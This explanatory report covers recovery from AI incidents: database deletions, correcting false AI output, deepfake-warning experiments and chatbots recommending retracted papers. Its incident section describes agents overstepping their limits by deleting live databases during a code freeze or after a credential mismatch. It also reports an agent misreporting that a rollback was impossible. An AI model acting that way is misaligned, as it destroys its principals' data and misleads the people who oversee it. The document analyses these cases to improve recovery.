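| PocketOS, April 2026 | The live database and the backups the company could see | About nine seconds | All the data, from the host's offsite backups |
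| A developer's website, July 2026 | The contents of all 22 tables | Ten minutes | Most of it, from backups and other copies |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | The finished edit of a television season | Not reported | Nothing, though the raw footage survived |

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the business community SaaStr, was trying out a programming agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent changed his live systems during a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes. After deleting the database, it told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and got his data back.

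If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent months rebuilding data that he could restore at once. Trying a restore on a separate copy takes little effort, so there is no reason to rely on the agent's answer about whether it will work. The agent also told him that it had panicked. A model writes such explanations after the event, so they cannot replace a log of the commands it ran.

PocketOS's agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials didn't match. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that the agent decided on its own to fix this by deleting a volume. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

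The data then looked unrecoverable. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the backups no longer appeared in the customer's dashboard. Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) quotes the agent describing deleting a volume as the "most destructive, irreversible action possible".

But Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of fires and hardware failures, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the company restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper getting involved. The disruption lasted 30 hours, so most of that time passed before the successful restore began. An emergency contact at the host and a list of the copies it keeps could have shortened the outage far more than faster software. Railway has since changed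 the command the agent used so that it waits 48 hours before deleting anything.

The recovery in July 2026 was less complete. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5, which had direct access to the live database of his personal website. The agent ran a command that empties a scratch database and then uses it for calculations, but it gave the command the live database's address instead. The command began rebuilding the tables from an outdated plan that didn't include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two vanished completely.

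In this case the agent noticed the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Such an admission warrants immediate action, although an agent's opinion about what can be recovered is not very reliable. A check of the restored copy has to start with a list of the tables that should exist, because comparing row counts in the surviving tables would not have revealed the missing ones. The check should also include the date of the newest record, which would show if the backup is months old.

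It's doubtful that the television incident involved an agent. The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* had disappeared weeks before its November 22 premiere. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed an AI agent that the production company, Mastiff, had given access to its server, and Tom's Hardware used that account in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

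The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, noted that the first remarks by TV4's programme director did not rule out AI involvement. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found no AI involvement. TV4 has more access to the facts than anonymous sources do, but none of these reports cites server logs, which could settle whether AI was involved.

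The accident led to months of work because the backup failed, regardless of who deleted the season. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to cut the whole season again, and TV4 has moved the launch to 2027. A test restore of one episode at any time before the deletion would probably have exposed the fault.

### Effects that no backup reaches

A restored database may not match records held elsewhere. Suppose an agent damages a shop's records at 10:20 and the shop restores its copy from 10:00. If 30 customers paid in between, the payment company has 30 payments with no matching order in the shop's records. The shop's system could also resend emails from those 20 minutes, just as a rewound agent can. The shop should keep outgoing mail and payments switched off until staff have compared the restored records with those of the payment company and the mail server.

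Those outside records are also the best way to find out what the agent did, because its own log may be incomplete. The mailbox shows whom the agent wrote to, bank records show what it paid, and a platform's activity page shows what it published. Staff can then decide case by case whether a compensating action would help.

A follow-up email can add to the harm. In December 2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI models use their own computers and email accounts, sent unsolicited thank-you messages to well-known programmers. One recipient, Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, responded with a furious public post. The agents had damaged nothing that could be restored. Apologising to every recipient would have meant more unsolicited email, so it makes more sense to apologise to those who complained and block further messages. A second message is clearly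 worth the annoyance only when it corrects a dangerous error.

Refunds for an agent's purchases depend on the seller's terms. Posts the agent has published need the same takedown, search-engine and archive requests as any other output.

What the operator can do after a disclosure depends on the kind of information. If the agent posted a password, the operator can change it so that the posted one no longer works. A patient's medical record can't be replaced this way, so if the agent sent one to a stranger, the operator can only tell the patient what happened and ask the stranger to delete the record.

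## Correcting the record with people who saw the content

Deleting a false output doesn't change what people came to believe while it was online. The woman in the invented case could have every public copy of the fake nude removed and still work with colleagues who think it is real. Someone has to decide whom to tell and how publicly.

### Choosing how to tell people

| Measure | Whom it reaches | When it suits | How it can spread the content |
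|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | Known recipients | The provider or operator has a list of them | Recipients may forward it or look for the original |
| Public correction | Anyone, including people who never saw the falsehood | The audience was large or unknown, or the error is dangerous | It introduces the claim to new people |
| Label on the original | People who open the post from then on | The post can safely stay online | The post keeps circulating, and copies lack the label |
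| Formal retraction | Readers of the page, and of databases that record retractions | A publisher withdraws an article or report | It can draw attention to the withdrawn work |

For the fake nude, a private notice is usually the only sensible choice, because a public statement naming the woman would alert strangers to the picture. The sender can tell known recipients that AI made the picture and ask them to delete it, without attaching or describing it.

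A public correction reduces the number of people who believe a falsehood only if

E × r × d > N × s

Here *E* is the number of people who saw the falsehood, *r* is the share of them who see the correction, and *d* is how far the correction lowers the share of those who believe the claim. *N* is the number of newcomers who learn of the claim from the correction, and *s* is the share of them who end up believing it. Suppose 200 people saw a false accusation, and a correction reaches half of them and lowers belief by 30 percentage points, leaving 30 fewer believers. If the correction also reaches 20,000 newcomers and 1 percent of them end up believing the accusation, it creates 200 new believers. If 100,000 people had seen the accusation, the same correction would leave 15,000 fewer believers, far more than the 200 it would create.

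The formula works poorly when the error is a wrong drug dose. People who first see the wrong dose in a warning that also gives the right one are unlikely to be harmed, so a public warning makes sense even if few people saw the original error.

Some platforms can notify part of an audience. On X, users can attach a Community Note to a misleading post, which becomes public once enough raters find the note helpful. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* explains that X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to the post, but only after the note has been visible for 24 hours. Musk has said that they will get direct messages too, but people who only read the post receive neither.

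The label also comes late. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. If engagement halves every nine hours, as the Facebook data on news posts implied, about two thirds of it has happened by then. The notification would follow at about 39 hours, after 95 percent of the engagement. But a late notification is more useful than a late label because it goes to people who have already seen the post. During two hurricanes in 2024, only 10 percent of the popular false claims that ISD sampled got a visible note.

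### Why a corrected falsehood keeps its influence

People often keep using false information in their judgements after a clear and credible correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) describe one explanation in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. People build a mental model of an event, and a correction that removes one piece leaves a gap. Someone who hears that a politician caused a crash, and later that the accusation was fake, no longer knows who caused it. The gap is uncomfortable, so they may fall back on the false accusation because it is the only answer they have.

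In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether this happens when people know that a video is fake. Their first experiment had 175 American participants. After a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake", 75 of them watched a deepfake in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admits taking a bribe. The other 100 watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

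Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40. This gap was almost as large as the typical spread of individual ratings (Cohen's d = 0.96).

The second experiment, with 275 Americans, added real videos, groups that received no warning, and a general warning that deepfakes exist. The third had 223 participants in Britain and used a different deepfake, in which a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The table shows how many viewers of the fake videos judged the person guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

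| Experiment | No warning | General warning | Specific warning | Confession inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, bribery | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2, bribery | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3, eating meat | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the specific warning removed about half of the video's effect. It cut the share from 86.5 to 47.1 percent, compared with 10.4 percent in the control group. The warned group still rated Carter guiltier than the control group did (d = 0.60). In the third experiment, warned viewers of the fake video gave lower guilt ratings than unwarned viewers of a real video (d = 0.53), but their average rating was still on the guilty side.

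Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain these results. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

These results might be partly explained by the fictional setting. Carter and his bribe were invented, so some viewers may have treated the confession as part of the story, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. The warning also said only that the video was fake, not that Carter was innocent, although the logical answer would still have been "impossible to say". And viewers got the warning before the video, whereas most corrections after an AI incident reach people who have already made up their minds.

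Worryingly, the general warning lowered guilt ratings without convincing viewers that this particular video was fake, and it lowered them for the real video too. When the specific warning wrongly called the real confession fake, it still cut the share of viewers who judged Carter guilty because of the video from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. A provider should therefore check its logs before telling the public that a recording is fake, because a mistaken label could clear someone who really said those words.

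### Which corrections do better

Spearing and colleagues repeated the test in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. Everyone read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a politician as the driver. The warning accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in guilt ratings in the first experiment and 6 percent in the second (partial eta squared of 0.126 and 0.060). In both experiments, warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than people who had only read the briefing did.

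The researchers also tried to strengthen the warning by making the witness less believable. Giving her an Indian accent instead of a British one raised the guilt ratings, perhaps because British viewers notice the flaws in an artificial voice more easily when the accent is familiar. Telling viewers that she had fraud convictions lowered the ratings, but even combined with the warning, this only halved the video's effect. Discrediting the person shown would also be an unfair way to correct a real deepfake, since that person never made the accusation.

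If the gap explanation is right, a correction should supply the missing information, such as who was driving or where the politician was at the time. Neither experiment tested this. Spearing and colleagues cite an earlier study of a misleading AI-written article, in which a general warning that AI makes errors had no effect on its own but eliminated the article's influence when combined with a later correction.

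The most hopeful result comes from debriefing, in which researchers tell participants what they faked and why. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) presented invented political scandals to 443 people as homemade deepfakes, audio or text. The deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases cut people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 percent, though they weren't consistently more effective than text. A follow-up with 300 people found that the scandals had no lasting measurable effect on beliefs or memories after the debriefing. A private notice from the provider is the closest equivalent to a debriefing, because the company whose model produced the falsehood can explain how it happened. Unlike participants in a debriefing, though, customers can ignore an emailed notice.

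Correcting a belief doesn't necessarily repair a reputation. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment with over 3,000 people in the US and the Netherlands. The fake videos showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters and a moderate Dutch politician attacking immigrants. Viewers mostly doubted the videos, yet their opinion of both politicians fell. A fact-check made the videos even less believable but didn't restore those opinions.

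Most of the damage to Pelosi's image faded within a week, but American participants who saw the fake clip twice thought even less of her. A correction should therefore leave out the clip. A private person's image may not recover as well, because strangers have no earlier impression of that person to return to.

### Ars Technica's retraction

On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about the agent that had attacked Scott Shambaugh. The story included false AI output, quoting his blog with words he had never written or said. Shambaugh pointed this out publicly. The site had complete control of the article and removed it 102 minutes after publishing it.

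MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026) quotes the first notice, which gave the headline and the times of publication and removal. The only reason it gave was that the story "did not meet our standards". Readers who had believed the quotations couldn't learn from the notice that they were false.

Two days later, on Sunday, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher wrote that an AI tool had generated the quotations and that the source had not said them, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. He apologised to readers and to Shambaugh, and said a review of recent work had found no other cases.

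One of the two reporters took responsibility the same day. According to his account in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he was ill with a fever and had tried an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from the blog. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. His admission is useful because other newsrooms can learn from it which step to check.

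The article's address led to an error page when 404 Media checked it on Sunday, so anyone who followed an old link found no explanation. The full text survived in a web archive, and Shambaugh linked to that copy while explaining what was wrong with the article. He and 404 Media each reproduced an invented quotation and identified it as false. One of them also warned that inaccurate content can become part of a persistent public record.

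Ars Technica could have done better by keeping the page at its old address and replacing the story with a notice that listed each false quotation beside what Shambaugh had written. The notice would have repeated the false quotations, but they were dull rather than abusive, and readers could have checked whether they had relied on them.

The site closed its readers' discussion on February 27. Its creative director said that the review was complete and promised a guide to how the site uses AI, but declined to discuss personnel. Harrison Dupré confirmed that the reporter had lost his job. Readers learned this from another publication, but a list of the false quotations would have mattered more for the record.

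The agent's original post was harder to correct because it stayed online without a label. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. This is an informal estimate by the person under attack, but it suggests that a correction on a separate page doesn't reach many of the people who need it.

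### Retracted papers that chatbots still recommend

Scientific journals have the most developed system for withdrawing false claims, with formal notices and public databases, but chatbots often miss the retractions. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that researchers asked ChatGPT to judge the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or serious concern.

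This may be because nobody had asked about retractions. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three downloadable models, without web access, on 161 widely discussed retracted articles. The models wrongly classified 82 to 88 percent of the articles as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong. In about 49,000 answers about sound articles, they falsely reported a retraction only 55 times.

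Web search helps only if the tool checks the right record. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 by asking each one five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers, while three tools built for researchers did so for none. The scoring was strict, since calling a retracted paper "controversial" counted as an error, but a doctor reading that word wouldn't know that the journal had retracted the paper.

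A tool that is better at finding papers can spread more retracted work. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with 93 questions based on retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT was the best at identifying the paper behind each question, and 74 of its answers relied on retracted work, compared with 53 of Grok 3's and one of DeepSeek's.

These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, but the problem persists. For *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (2026), McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT in October 2026 for trustworthy research on two topics. It recommended one paper retracted in 2017 and another retracted in 2024 for falsified data. Two chosen examples don't give an error rate, but they show that a chatbot can still recommend a paper nine years after its retraction.

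Human editors are also slow to correct the record. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers in English Wikipedia. Editors had added about half of them before the retraction, and another fifth afterwards without a warning in the text. Together, these two groups of citations lasted a median of 3.68 years. Editors fixed them sooner when a program called RetractionBot had flagged them, and later when the retracted paper had many academic citations.

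Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. The models recognised the retractions in eight of nine attempts. The sample is tiny, but the models succeeded because the warning was in the text they were given. A company that corrects an AI-written report should likewise put the correction in the title and the file itself, so that later copies include it. It should also send the correction to anyone known to have cited the report.

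### False statements about named people

The AI Incident Database lists some of the false statements that chatbots have made about people, but there is no formal system for retracting them like the one journals use for papers. A provider can stop its own product from repeating such a statement by blocking the person's name. In 2023, ChatGPT told users that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. By late 2024, ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write his name. This prevented the false claim, but also any true answer about him or anyone else called Brian Hood. It had no effect on other companies' models or on saved answers. Grok later repeated a nickname from its own scandal, which shows how a claim can return through other people's pages.

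A lawsuit can lead to a public apology when a complaint has not, as the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's dispute with Meta shows. In August 2024 Starbuck learned from a screenshot on X that Meta's chatbot was falsely linking him to the attack on the US Capitol. He complained to the company, and in April 2025 he sued for defamation, saying the false claims had continued. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, then apologised publicly and admitted that the company's first fix had not solved the underlying problem.

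Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025. Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI, and neither side disclosed whether Meta had paid him. The lawsuit brought a public apology and some influence over the product, but no court ruled on whether Meta was liable. The announced terms didn't include a notice to users who had received the false answers, and Meta couldn't withdraw the screenshot. A claimant in a similar case could also ask for a notice in every stored conversation that contains the claim, and for a permanent page that other chatbots could find, stating that the claim is false.

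### What to put in a correction

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells parents to give a children's medicine every two hours, when the correct interval is six. The pharmacy should send a warning at once and add the missing details as it learns them. A complete correction would cover the following points.

| Question | What the pharmacy could write |
|---|---|
| What was wrong, and what is right? | "Our chatbot said every two hours. The correct interval is six hours." |
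| What should readers do? | "Follow the printed label. If your child has had extra doses, call a doctor or poison centre now." |
| When did it happen? | "From 9 a.m. on Monday to 2 p.m. on Tuesday, UK time." |
| Who was affected? | "The chatbot gave this answer in 340 conversations. We have emailed 310 customers but have no contact details for the other 30." |
| How did it happen? | "The chatbot used the instructions for a different medicine." |
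| What has the pharmacy fixed? | "The chatbot no longer answers questions about doses." |
| What has it not fixed? | "Two forum posts still repeat the wrong interval. We have asked the forum to remove them and will update this page on Friday." |
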